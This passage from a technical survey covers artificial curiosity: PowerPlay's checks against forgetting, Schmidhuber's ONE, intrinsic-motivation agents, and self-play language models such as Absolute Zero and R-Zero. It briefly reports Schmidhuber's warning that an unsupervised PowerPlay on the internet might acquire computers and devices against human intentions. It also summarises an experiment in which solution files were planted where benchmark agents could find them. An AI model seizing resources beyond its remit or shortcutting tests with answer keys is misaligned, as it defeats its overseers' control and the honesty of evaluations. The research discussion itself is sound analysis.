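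PowerPlay's guarantee covers only the abilities on its list. At candidate 4, the solver could already turn (2, 3) into 3, so the task was not new and PowerPlay did not record it. After candidate 5, the solver's output for the same inputs is −2 + 3 + 1 = 2. It has lost the ability, and the checks did not detect the loss. Schmidhuber points out that a typical solver can do many things nobody has tested, because it generalises.

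The three tasks now also fix all three of the solver's weights, so it either solves a further task already or can't learn it without breaking an old one. Adding to the repertoire would require a larger solver.

### Making the checks cheaper

The obvious way to check for forgetting is to rerun every old task. Building a repertoire of 100 tasks this way takes 4,950 retests for the successful changes alone, and the search also has to test many unsuccessful ones. Schmidhuber described three ways to reduce the work.

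One is to keep a list for each component of the solver, such as a weight or a piece of code, of the tasks that use it. After a change, PowerPlay retests only the tasks on the lists of the changed components. In the example above, w₁ does not affect task 3, where x₁ is zero, so a change to w₁ alone requires retesting only tasks 1 and 2. A change to b requires retesting all three. When a task gets a new solution, PowerPlay updates the lists.

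These lists also influence what the system learns. Checking time counts towards a candidate's total time, so a change that affects few old tasks has a better chance of being found first. Schmidhuber therefore expected the solver to divide into fairly independent parts without anyone designing them.

Another way is to freeze every component that an accepted solution uses and let new solutions only add components. Old tasks then remain solvable without retests. New code can still call old code, so the solver doesn't have to start from scratch. But in the simplest version, each task number starts its own new piece of code, so the solver keeps growing and can never handle a new task with old code alone.

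A more flexible version, based on Schmidhuber's earlier program-search method, divides the search time in half. In one half, the search extends the existing program only when that program needs further instructions. Old solutions halt before that point, so the extension can't affect them. In the other half, the search tries a new program that may also take over old tasks, so the old tasks must be retested.

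The most general method is to search for a mathematical proof that the new solver, but not the old one, can do all the tasks. A proof could cover thousands of tasks without running any of them. But this method needs a complete formal description of how the solver works, and finding proofs can itself take a very long time. Srivastava and colleagues used retests in their experiments.

### Replaying old solutions in a changed world

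In a simulation, PowerPlay can restore the starting conditions of an old task and run it again. In the real world this may be impossible, because the surroundings have changed or the agent can't observe everything that matters. PowerPlay then uses a trace, a record of the inputs, actions and rewards from when the solver first solved the task. It feeds the recorded inputs to the new solver and checks that it produces the same actions. This doesn't disturb the environment and often uses fewer resources than a real trial.

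Checking a new solver against a recorded trace proves less than a real trial would. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch a cup from a table, and someone then moves the table. The new solver passes the check because it still produces the recorded movements in response to the recorded images, but those movements no longer reach the cup.

The check can also reject an improvement. A solver that now reaches the cup by a shorter route fails the check because its actions have changed. Schmidhuber accepted this, since the system can't tell in general whether a quicker success was due to skill or luck. He treated the same goal in a changed environment as a different task, even if the only change was noise in the inputs.

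This rule could bring back a version of the noisy TV problem. If every noisy variant of an old task counts as new, noise can supply an endless series of tasks. Srivastava and colleagues replied that the solver can eventually find a compact solution that works for all the variants it has seen. Their test used a photograph that never changed, so it provides no evidence for or against this claim.

A less strict version estimates performance from a limited number of real trials. This detects the moved table, but it requires assumptions about how repeatable the trials are. Another version accepts a change if the probability of losing any old solution is below a fixed limit. The limit applies to each change separately, so the total risk can grow as changes accumulate.

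### Trading one skill for another

Schmidhuber also described a version that permits forgetting when the total cost falls. One possible cost function is

Cost = L + α Σ [ t(T) − r(T) ]

where L is the length of the solver in bits and the sum runs over all tasks so far, including the proposed one. The time t(T) is how long the solver needs for task T, or a fixed maximum if it fails. The bonus r(T) rewards it for succeeding, and α sets the weight of time against length. PowerPlay accepts a change if it lowers the cost by more than a chosen minimum.

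Suppose α is 1, the maximum time is 100 and the bonus is 120. The current solver can do tasks A and B, and a proposed change would teach it C but make it forget A.

| Contribution to the cost | Current solver | Changed solver |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 | 50 |
| Task A | 10 − 120 = −110 | 100 |
| Task B | 20 − 120 = −100 | 20 − 120 = −100 |
| Task C | 100 | 5 − 120 = −115 |
| Total | −60 | −65 |

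The cost falls by 5, so PowerPlay accepts the change if the required minimum decrease is less than 5. The solver has exchanged A for C only because C takes five fewer steps. In his introduction, Schmidhuber wrote that this version doesn't reduce average performance on previously solved tasks. The example shows that it can with this cost function, because the gain on the new task may outweigh the loss of an old one.

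The loss need not be permanent. Task A stays in the sum, so relearning it at the old speed would lower the cost by 210, as long as the solver can still do the other tasks. The 1997 success-story algorithm did not keep a list of old problems.

### The experiments of 2012

Srivastava and colleagues tested PowerPlay in two experiments. In the first, a small network divided the points of a square into two classes. To invent a task, the search picked a point and assigned it the opposite of the network's current label, so the network always failed at first. The network then trained on all the points collected so far, and PowerPlay accepted the result if every label was right. The search spent about half its time simplifying the network by shrinking its weights instead of inventing tasks.

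The boundary between the two classes was nearly straight at first and became more and more curved, which Srivastava and colleagues interpreted as developmental stages. This order follows from the design, because a straight boundary is easier to find and later points have to contradict it. But the network was learning to remember a growing set of arbitrary labels, which is a reasonable test of the checks on old skills but a weak test of general problem solving.

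The second experiment used a new kind of network, which Schmidhuber (2012) described in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks*. An ordinary network sends signals through almost all its connections for every input, so almost every task would be on every connection's list. In a self-delimiting network, the neurons compete in small groups, and only the winner of each group passes on a signal. A halt neuron ends the computation when it becomes active. The system records which connections carried a signal, and uses this record to update the lists and reset the network. The reset takes no longer than the computation itself.

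The network controlled a movable window on a photograph of the city of Lugano. The window covered 81 by 81 pixels and gave the network 25 brightness values, with finer detail in the centre. Eight outputs chose the direction and size of each movement. A round went roughly like this:

1. The search generated a new task input, which stayed the same throughout the computation.
2. It checked whether the current network halted on this input. If it did, the task was not new.
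3. If it did not, the search randomly changed between one and fifteen weights.
4. If the changed network halted, the final activity of three internal neurons became the goal of the task.
5. PowerPlay accepted the change if the network still ended in the recorded internal state for every earlier task.

The search therefore looked for a change that made the network halt, and only then set the goal, which was whatever state the network had halted in. Step 2 also got only a random share of the time, from none to half, so some tasks may have counted as new because the current network ran out of time.

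In one eight-hour run on an ordinary PC, the system learned 340 tasks. Only 67 of them were new skills, with action sequences of up to 27 steps. The other 273 made the network simpler or quicker by reducing either the sum of its squared weights or how often the old tasks used its connections, without making the other measure worse. Srivastava and colleagues wrote that many other runs gave consistent results.

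The solutions to old tasks tended to use fewer connections and fewer window movements over time. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the network was building internal representations of its interactions with the photograph. A simpler explanation is that the checks covered only the final internal state, so the network could pass them even if it changed or dropped the window movements that had first produced that state.

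The network had 1,120 connections and used about 600 of them for a typical task. Learning a new skill changed an average of 2.9 weights, far fewer than the average of eight expected if the number were chosen at random between one and fifteen. This is good evidence that new skills reused most of the existing network. Srivastava and colleagues attributed the small changes to PowerPlay's preference for quick checks. Small changes are also less likely to break an old skill, so they would have passed the checks more often even if checking had taken no time.

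It is less clear from the experiment how much work the lists saved. If a typical task uses 600 of 1,120 connections, a random change to three connections would leave only about 10% of old tasks unaffected (0.46³ ≈ 0.10), and PowerPlay would have to retest the other 90%. Its search should do better than chance by favouring connections that few tasks use, and the network did come to use different connections for different tasks. After 227 tasks, however, every skill in the repertoire still used the same 110 connections. Srivastava and colleagues argued that search time need not grow in proportion to the repertoire, but they did not report the number of retests or compare their system with one that retested everything.

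They also gave the network no tasks from outside. They planned to test later whether a system that had run PowerPlay for a while would learn such tasks faster.

### Trivial tasks and useful ones

A solver with plenty of spare components could keep adding trivial tasks for a long time. It could learn to answer 1 when the task number is 17, then 1 when it is 18, and so on, using a new component each time. Such tasks are quick to find and check because they don't affect anything else. Schmidhuber acknowledged that many easy tasks might keep PowerPlay from learning hard ones, at least temporarily.

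He replied that a solver of limited size eventually runs out of unused parts, so it has to find common solutions for several tasks. He added that a solver that generalises will soon be able to do many easy tasks it has never practised, so those tasks no longer count as new. He expected reuse to begin well before storage ran out, because adapting old code is often quicker than writing new code.

The replies are plausible for a small solver, but a large one may have room for an enormous number of trivial tasks. Generalisation also doesn't guarantee that the remaining tasks are worthwhile. In the first experiment of 2012, the search found new tasks despite the network's generalisation simply by requiring the opposite label.

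Schmidhuber wrote that inventing something new without losing something old will also become more and more difficult for the system. He compared this to people learning fewer truly new behaviours after early childhood. The argument of Srivastava and colleagues about search time is consistent with this, because lists can limit the computation needed for checking but can't add capacity to a solver that has none left, like the one with three weights.

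Schmidhuber listed two further ways in which PowerPlay falls short of an ideal curious agent that learns from its whole history. First, PowerPlay keeps a selective list of solved tasks and may discard the rest of its experience. He noted that it could instead store everything and always allow "compress the history better" as a task. Second, the basic version makes only a yes-or-no decision about each candidate, while the ideal agent would measure how much it had learned. He pointed to the cost-based version as a more flexible alternative, but that version gives up the strict guarantee, as the trade of A for C shows.

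A user would want PowerPlay to help with tasks it did not invent. The user can insert these external tasks into the sequence, which also steers later self-invented tasks in a useful direction. Or the user can copy the solver and train the copy on an external task without requiring it to keep the old skills. This may be much quicker than starting from scratch if the old solutions contain something reusable.

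Schmidhuber conceded that one can always design external tasks that the self-made tasks do not help solve, and that the self-made tasks "may turn out to slow down the search". He added that the benefits of curious exploration seem obvious in the real world, and called for research on when they occur. This real-world argument is weak support for PowerPlay, because the system's first tests used a square of points and a single photograph.

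He ends the paper by advising against running a general version of PowerPlay without control on the internet, where it might acquire more computers and physical devices. Such a system would change in ways that are hard to predict, and its curiosity might conflict with human intentions.

### One Big Net For Everything

Schmidhuber (2018), in *One Big Net For Everything*, proposed a successor that replaces the strict check with retraining. A single recurrent network, which he called ONE, acts as both controller and world model. It learns a new skill as follows:

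1. The system makes a copy of the trained network and a copy of the network as it was before any training.
2. Both copies try to learn the new task by trial and error, with equal time, until one succeeds or the time runs out.
3. The system records the inputs and outputs of the successful copy.
4. It retrains ONE to reproduce this record, along with the records of all old skills that are still worth keeping. At the same time, ONE learns to predict inputs from the records of all trials, including the failures.

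The copies can forget everything else, because ONE itself doesn't change until step 4. This division also speeds up learning. Finding a skill by trial and error is slow, but once a record of it exists, a network can learn to imitate it by ordinary gradient descent, without further trials in the environment.

Schmidhuber's example is a robot in a maze that has to obey spoken commands. One copy learns to walk to the north-east corner, and another later learns to walk to the north-west corner, both ignoring the speech. During retraining, ONE gets both records together with the commands, so it can learn which command goes with which corner. With trial and error alone, it would have had to discover speech recognition as well.

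The untrained copy is a safeguard because earlier learning can get in the way, as Schmidhuber had conceded in 2011. If what the trained copy has learned makes the new task harder, the untrained copy can still learn the task from scratch. The two copies share the time equally, so the search takes at most about twice as long as it would with the untrained copy alone.

Unlike PowerPlay, the 2018 design doesn't guarantee that old skills survive. Schmidhuber wrote that retraining in limited time can't be expected to compress everything perfectly, though he expected repeated retraining to improve performance on all tasks. The retraining is a form of replay, and he suggested three ways to reduce the work. The system could replay only a selection of old trials, give smaller learning rates to weights that are often used but have hardly varied (since many tasks may depend on them), or use PowerPlay's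 lists to retest only the affected tasks.

Most of the design concerns tasks that people provide. The system can order these tasks by spending a fixed time on each unsolved one and doubling the time if it solves none. It can instead use PowerPlay's search for new tasks. The report contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well one network would keep hundreds of skills, or whether the time spent on retraining would eventually exceed the time saved.

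In a post that Pluimers (2025) reproduced in *Jürgen Schmidhuber on X*, Schmidhuber claimed that DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, uses elements of ONE, his 2018 proposal. ONE combines two networks into a single network by distillation, which trains one network to reproduce what another does. But distillation is a common technique with many uses, and using it doesn't test whether ONE would keep its old skills.

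### Later relatives of PowerPlay

Researchers still cite PowerPlay as a forerunner. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) groups it with POET and XLand, two later systems that widen the range of problems an agent meets during training. *Absolute Zero* (2025), a paper on language models that train on problems they write themselves, also cites it. Both papers cite PowerPlay for the idea of self-invented tasks, without testing its guarantee against forgetting.

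*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) comes closer to PowerPlay's way of storing skills. Its robot agents invent play tasks, verify their attempts and save successful programs in a library for later tasks. Adding a program leaves the others unchanged, much like freezing used components. But the agents favour new tasks at which they expect to succeed about half the time, while PowerPlay takes the first task it can find, solve and check.

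## Agents that choose their own goals and write their own tasks

PowerPlay builds its repertoire by searching through programs. Other researchers started with reinforcement learning agents and looked for ways to turn what an agent finds while exploring into reusable skills. Some of these agents choose their own goals. Since 2025, language models have also trained on problems they write themselves.

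### Turning surprising events into skills

In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez (2004) stored each skill as an option. An option consists of the states where the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. The agent can choose a learned option as if it were a single action.

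Their agent explored a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The researchers decided in advance to count changes in light and sound as interesting. When such an event first happened, the agent created an option for making it happen again and began to learn a model that predicted it. The intrinsic reward was proportional to 1 − P, where P was the probability the model had assigned to the event. With a constant of 1, an event with a P of 0.2 earned 0.8. Once P had risen to 0.95, the event earned only 0.05, and the agent turned to other things.

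The monkey cried out only if the bell rang in the dark while music was playing. One way to make it cry out takes 14 basic actions, partly because the agent needs light to find the right block. With options for the light, the music and the bell, the agent needs only four choices: turn on the light, turn on the music, turn off the light and ring the bell. The agent learned the simple skills first. When the researchers added an external reward for the monkey's cry, the agent learned to collect it faster than an agent without intrinsic reward.

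Each option has its own policy, so learning to ring the bell does not have to overwrite the skill of switching on the light. But the reward was still a form of prediction error, so the agent could have kept returning to a bell that rang at random.

### Choosing regions and goals by learning progress

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner (2007) dealt with noise by rewarding learning progress, which they measured separately for different kinds of situation. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, they describe a robot that splits its growing memory into regions of similar situations and actions. Each region has its own predictor and record of recent errors. The robot considers several possible actions, looks up the region each belongs to, and usually takes the action whose region has shown the largest recent fall in average error.

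Suppose the average error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 in one region, stayed at 0.9 in a noisy region, and fallen from 0.05 to 0.04 in a region the robot has nearly mastered. Progress is then 0.3, 0 and 0.01, so the robot concentrates on the first region, where its error is falling fastest.

In one simulation, a robot could make sounds of different pitch near a toy. At some pitches the toy jumped to the robot, at others it stopped, and at the rest it moved at random. The robot first concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, because their result was the easiest to predict. It then moved to the sounds that stopped the toy, and largely avoided those that made it move at random. A real robot dog on a baby's play mat also progressed from simple activities to more complicated ones. The researchers chose the toys and the available movements, but they did not program the order of the activities.

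A robot that can predict what a toy will do may still be unable to make the toy do it. Sébastien Forestier and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, therefore had agents set themselves goals and measured their progress in reaching them. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The agent picks an object, favouring those with which it has been making progress.
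2. It picks a goal for that object, such as moving a ball to a certain place.
3. It looks up the stored trial whose result came closest to the goal and varies that movement slightly.
4. It carries out the new movement and stores it along with its effect on every object.

The last step makes failures useful. If the agent aims for a joystick position, misses it and happens to move the ball, the trial becomes a starting point for later goals with the ball. A humanoid robot that explored this way learned to use one object as a tool for moving another, although nobody had given it a target and some of the objects around it were distractors that it could not control.

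The agent's skills are stored trials and, like entries in a lookup table, they do not change when it learns something new. But people still have to define the objects and the kinds of goals.

### One agent sets tasks for another

An agent can also get its tasks from an opponent. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, used a proposer and a solver that take turns controlling the same body. The proposer acts for a while and then stops. The solver must either undo what the proposer did or, if the researchers can reset the environment, reach the same final state. If the proposer takes t_P steps and the solver takes t_S, their rewards are, apart from a constant,

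proposer: max(0, t_S − t_P)

solver: −t_S

Suppose the proposer spends 5 steps moving a box and the solver needs 12 to move it back. The proposer gets a reward of 7. If it had spent 10 steps on a task that also took the solver 12, its reward would have been only 2. The proposer therefore looks for tasks that are quick for itself and slow for the solver. As the solver improves, these tasks stop earning a reward and the proposer has to find others.

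The proposer first carries out each task itself, so the solver never has to repeat something impossible. In most of the experiments, a solver trained this way later needed fewer episodes with external reward to learn a task the researchers set.

### Language models as proposer and solver

*Absolute Zero*, which cites this work for a similar reward, uses one language model in both roles. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer.

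The system runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. This is a crude protection against noise, because the test by itself would let through half of all programs that return the result of a fair coin toss.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the Python check so that the model could ask ordinary mathematical questions. They start with two copies of a model, one for each role, and repeat this cycle:

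1. The proposer trains by writing questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how far the answers agree.
2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those for which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree with the most common one.
3. The solver trains on these questions and earns a reward for giving the most common answer, since nobody has supplied the correct one.

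If p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 |p − ½|

The system subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. In *Absolute Zero*, the reward is 1 minus the share of correct answers, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds.

| p | Reward in *Absolute Zero* | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
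| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

*Absolute Zero* describes its reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never gets right. R-Zero's reward is in fact highest for tasks of moderate difficulty.

The argument for questions of medium difficulty is that the solver trains by comparing several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of earning 1. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to this variance. The proof gives only a lower bound, so it doesn't show that a solver learns most from questions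 it gets right half the time.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *SPICE* (2025), whose system takes its questions from documents, compared the two rewards. The overall score was 43.6 with R-Zero's reward and 40.7 with *Absolute Zero*'s. (A third reward, based on the variance of the answers, did better than both.) But when Chae, Alam and Rastogi put a reward that peaks at 50% into the *Absolute Zero* system, accuracy fell by 2% (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

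Both rewards measure how hard a task is now rather than learning progress. Suppose R-Zero's proposer generates a question about what a coin will show on its next toss. The solver's answers split evenly, so the proposer receives the full reward. If "heads" is the most common answer, the solver then trains to answer "heads". Its answers soon agree and the reward disappears, just as it would if the solver had learned something. The proposer can then get more reward by generating another unanswerable question. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the related criticism that the solver's uncertainty reveals how confused it is but not whether a problem would help it learn to use tools.

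### Gains and what produced them

On a combined score for programming and mathematics, *Absolute Zero* raised a seven-billion-weight model from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had trained only on programs. Larger models gained more. After about 200 training steps, a three-billion-weight model stopped improving on tasks like those it had practised. R-Zero raised a four-billion-weight model from 42.6 to 49.9 on mathematics tests.

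Part of the improvement came from practice on self-written problems, whether or not the proposer was trained. In *Absolute Zero*, another model's score rose from 39.8 to 46.8, and it still reached 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver. The proposer's training mattered more in R-Zero, where the mathematics score reached only 45.0 with an untrained proposer.

Chae and colleagues tested whether training with *Absolute Zero* let models solve problems they could not solve before. They gave each model many attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the original models caught up and were slightly ahead, although the lead could be due to chance. This suggests that training mainly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. The answers also became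 less varied during training, similar to the collapse of σ in robot controllers. Chae and colleagues tested only fairly small models.

### Plateaus and narrowing tasks

The gains stopped within a few cycles. R-Zero's smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one cycle and then got worse. The four-billion-weight model improved for three cycles and dropped sharply in the fourth. When a single model played both roles, its score fell from the second cycle onwards.

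Huang and colleagues concluded that wrong answers in the training data only partly explained the models' decline, and suggested that the models were also losing variety by training on their own output. In one analysis, the share of correct training answers for the four-billion-weight model fell from 71% in the first cycle to 42% in the fourth. But the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its training answers were still right, while the larger one was still improving at 49%.

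*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) reports such a loss in the proposer. Between the first and second cycles of a slightly modified R-Zero, the proposer's questions settled into a few types, most of them too easy. By the end of training, only 6.4% of the questions from a model with eight billion weights were in the useful range of difficulty. The repetition penalty didn't prevent this because it compares wording, and the proposer can ask the same kind of question in different words.

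Huang and colleagues had reported that the questions were getting harder. Both findings can be true, because Huang's group measured questions that had passed the difficulty filter, which removes easy ones.

As a remedy, Dineen and colleagues bar the proposer from using a random part of its vocabulary, chosen anew for each batch, so that it can't rely on fixed phrases that have earned reward before. After five cycles, the eight-billion-weight model averaged 43.8 on mathematics tests when the proposer lost a quarter of its vocabulary. The ordinary method reached 39.4, barely above the 38.9 measured before any training. For a four-billion-weight model, removing 15% of the vocabulary helped slightly, but removing 25% made the results worse.

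In much longer runs, the proposer can drift towards questions that are too complicated. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, blamed plateaus in learning on proposers that earn their reward with artificially complex problems. They gave the model a third role, a guide that scores each problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver can't yet do. They tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After 200 rounds, a model with seven billion weights solved more problems than one with 671 billion weights that had four attempts at each. This is strong evidence that the plateau is avoidable, at least where a computer can check every answer. But the target problems came from outside the system, so it was no longer choosing its direction entirely by itself.

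Other successors add more outside guidance or more roles. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the proposer a few examples written by people. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) verifies each problem's mathematical formulation and code, and considers a task for training if the solver gets it right in one to six of eight attempts. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge, and *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a coder that turns the proposer's ideas into images for the solver to reason about.

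### Do the solvers forget?

None of these systems re-checks every old skill as PowerPlay does, and their developers have measured forgetting only in passing.

The most direct evidence comes from R-Zero. Huang and colleagues tested the solvers from the first three cycles on 200 questions from the first cycle. The solvers scored 59%, 57% and 61%, compared with 48% for the untrained model. These scores show no sign of forgetting, but chance alone can easily shift a score on 200 questions by three or four points. The test also ended with the third cycle, before the sharp drop in the fourth.

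Some scores on other tests fell slightly. One model in *Absolute Zero* went from 73.2% to 71.3% on a programming test, a difference of about three problems. The eight-billion-weight model of Dineen and colleagues improved on several subjects it hadn't practised, but dropped from 66.1% to 64.6% on WinoGrande, which tests the use of common sense to interpret pronouns. The ordinary method had raised that score to 69.1%. These differences are too small to show much.

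Chae and colleagues listed forgetting as an open question. They found that self-play left about 46% of the weights in one model unchanged, fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning did but more than supervised fine-tuning did. Since Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, self-play might cause an amount between the two. Nobody has tested this, and counting changed weights is only an indirect guide to what a model has forgotten.

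Some of the designs include elements of replay. *Absolute Zero* stores every valid task and fills a batch with old ones if the proposer hasn't written enough new ones. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses the solver's recurring errors to decide what to ask next. If forgetting a skill caused such errors, the system might practise it again.

### Are today's agents curious?

Developers of language-model agents often describe their systems as curious or exploratory. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, arguing that a deployed language model has fixed weights and that most so-called exploration only varies the model's input or how it picks among possible outputs. Schmidhuber is a co-author, and the paper's definition of curiosity draws heavily on his work.

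They list five requirements. The first four define a curious agent, and each comes with a behavioural test that doesn't require looking inside the system. The fifth applies only when nobody tells the agent what to investigate.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions. | It states a prediction before acting, and researchers compare it with the result. |
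| Its predictions improve during the current task because of what it observes. | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that didn't get the same observations. |
| It chooses actions from which it expects to learn. | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops doing so when researchers remove the intrinsic reward. |
| It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text it can take in at once. | Its predictions stay accurate after researchers clear the context, but not if they also erase its stored memory. |
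| It chooses what to investigate. | None |

The 1995 agent of Storck and colleagues would meet the first four. It predicted its environment with a table of counts, improved the table with every observation, received the improvement as its reward, and kept the table permanently. Amayuelas and colleagues also accept that WorldLLM, the text-game system of Levy and colleagues, meets the first four.

They reject methods that reward a model for producing unusual text, because such a reward depends on the model's own output and doesn't measure anything about the environment. R-Zero's proposer reward appears to have the same flaw, since it depends only on whether the solver's answers agree. The objection is harder to apply to *Absolute Zero*, because Python runs the programs and checks the answers.

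Three objections concern what today's agents already do:

- In-context learning does improve a model's predictions as it reads more observations. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this can meet the first two requirements. They reply that the agent still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost when the observations leave the context. Elmoznino and colleagues trained a controller that does choose informative actions, which covers the third requirement in some environments but not the fourth.
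- Agents that use tools interact with a real environment. The reply is that an agent can run commands and read the results without improving any prediction.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can make learning permanent. The reply is that it usually happens between tasks, too late to influence what the agent does next in the current one.

The reply about fine-tuning depends on what counts as the agent. The agents of the 1990s learned throughout their lives, with no separate period of deployment. If the whole training run of a proposer and a solver counts as the agent's life, its weights do change in time to influence its next tasks, but not if only the finished model counts.

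The reply about in-context learning is weaker for agents that keep notes. An agent could write down its hypotheses, look for the experiment that best distinguishes them, and save the result in a file. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a system with this kind of memory could qualify as curious, though they doubt that it would work at scale. They also write that if the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. Their general claim that current agents "do not explore curiously" is stronger than that conclusion. The four tests they propose could settle many such cases, but they did not run them in the paper.

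An agent passes the retention test if it still knows what it learned after its context is cleared, even if learning the next task would overwrite that knowledge. To detect catastrophic forgetting, researchers would have to repeat the test after the agent had learned several other things.

### Agents that ignore what they find

In reply to the objection about tools, Amayuelas and colleagues cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), in which Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed complete solutions where agents were likely to come across them. In two of the benchmarks, the solution was a file with an obvious name. In the third, it was a command that, according to the help text, "returns the complete solution to this task". Engländer, Althammer and colleagues counted how often agents saw the solution and how often they did anything with it, such as opening the file.

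| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Did something with it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The ranges cover three models. For one of them, gpt-oss-120b, the AppWorld help text appeared in 97.5% of attempts, and the model used the command in 0.5% of attempts.

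Engländer and colleagues found no sign that agents avoid such a file because it looks like a trap. They had a language model read the agents' reasoning after they had seen a solution and left it alone, and it found no case of suspicion and usually no mention of the solution. The agents could understand the solutions, because they used them and solved far more tasks when the researchers put them in the instructions. Training could still have taught the agents to leave answer keys alone without saying so, but more reasoning made them use the solutions more often, which is evidence against this. On Terminal-Bench, the rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 11% with little reasoning to 37% with a lot.

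Agents were also about twice as likely to use what they had found if they had only a basic command line, without a special editing tool. The editing tool improved their scores, however, so in this case less curiosity went with better performance.

Narrow training reduced both curiosity and variety. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld solved 44% of the tasks there on its first attempt, while a model fine-tuned on a wider range of tasks solved 35%. With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained model solved more, 69% to 66%. It also used the planted solution more often. The researchers tried three kinds of fine-tuning to make agents respond to unexpected finds, and none worked.

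This is good evidence that these agents often overlook useful surprises, though all three models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better. Engländer and colleagues measured whether agents acted on a find, which they did in up to half of all runs on Terminal-Bench. They didn't measure predictions, so the experiment doesn't quite support the claim Amayuelas and colleagues cite it for, that tool-using agents don't measurably improve their predictions.

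### Answering questions and choosing them

Herrmann and colleagues divide science into answering given questions and coming up with good ones. The self-play experiments suggest that a model can be good at one without being good at the other. Dineen and colleagues paired a four-billion-weight solver with an eight-billion-weight proposer, which should have been much better at mathematics. The solver finished with an average score of 38.8, compared with 38.3 when the proposer was its own size. Training as a proposer didn't make the larger model better at solving problems either. It scored 38.9 before the training and 38.8 afterwards.

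Most systems for automated research still work on questions that people choose. Amayuelas and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, which improves programs according to a score its users define. They consider AutoDiscovery the closest to choosing its own questions, although people supply its datasets. It has a language model rate how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change in that rating as a reward in its search for further hypotheses.

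The usual tests are a poor measure of how well an agent chooses what to investigate. Amayuelas and colleagues note that two benchmarks for research agents, DiscoveryWorld and MLAgentBench, mainly score outcomes and don't measure whether an agent's predictions improved as it worked. Even the AI Scientist, a system that generates its own research hypotheses, is scored on its output rather than its discoveries. Improvement is hard to measure directly because an agent may predict well from its original training or something it looked up, rather than from what it learned in its own experiments.
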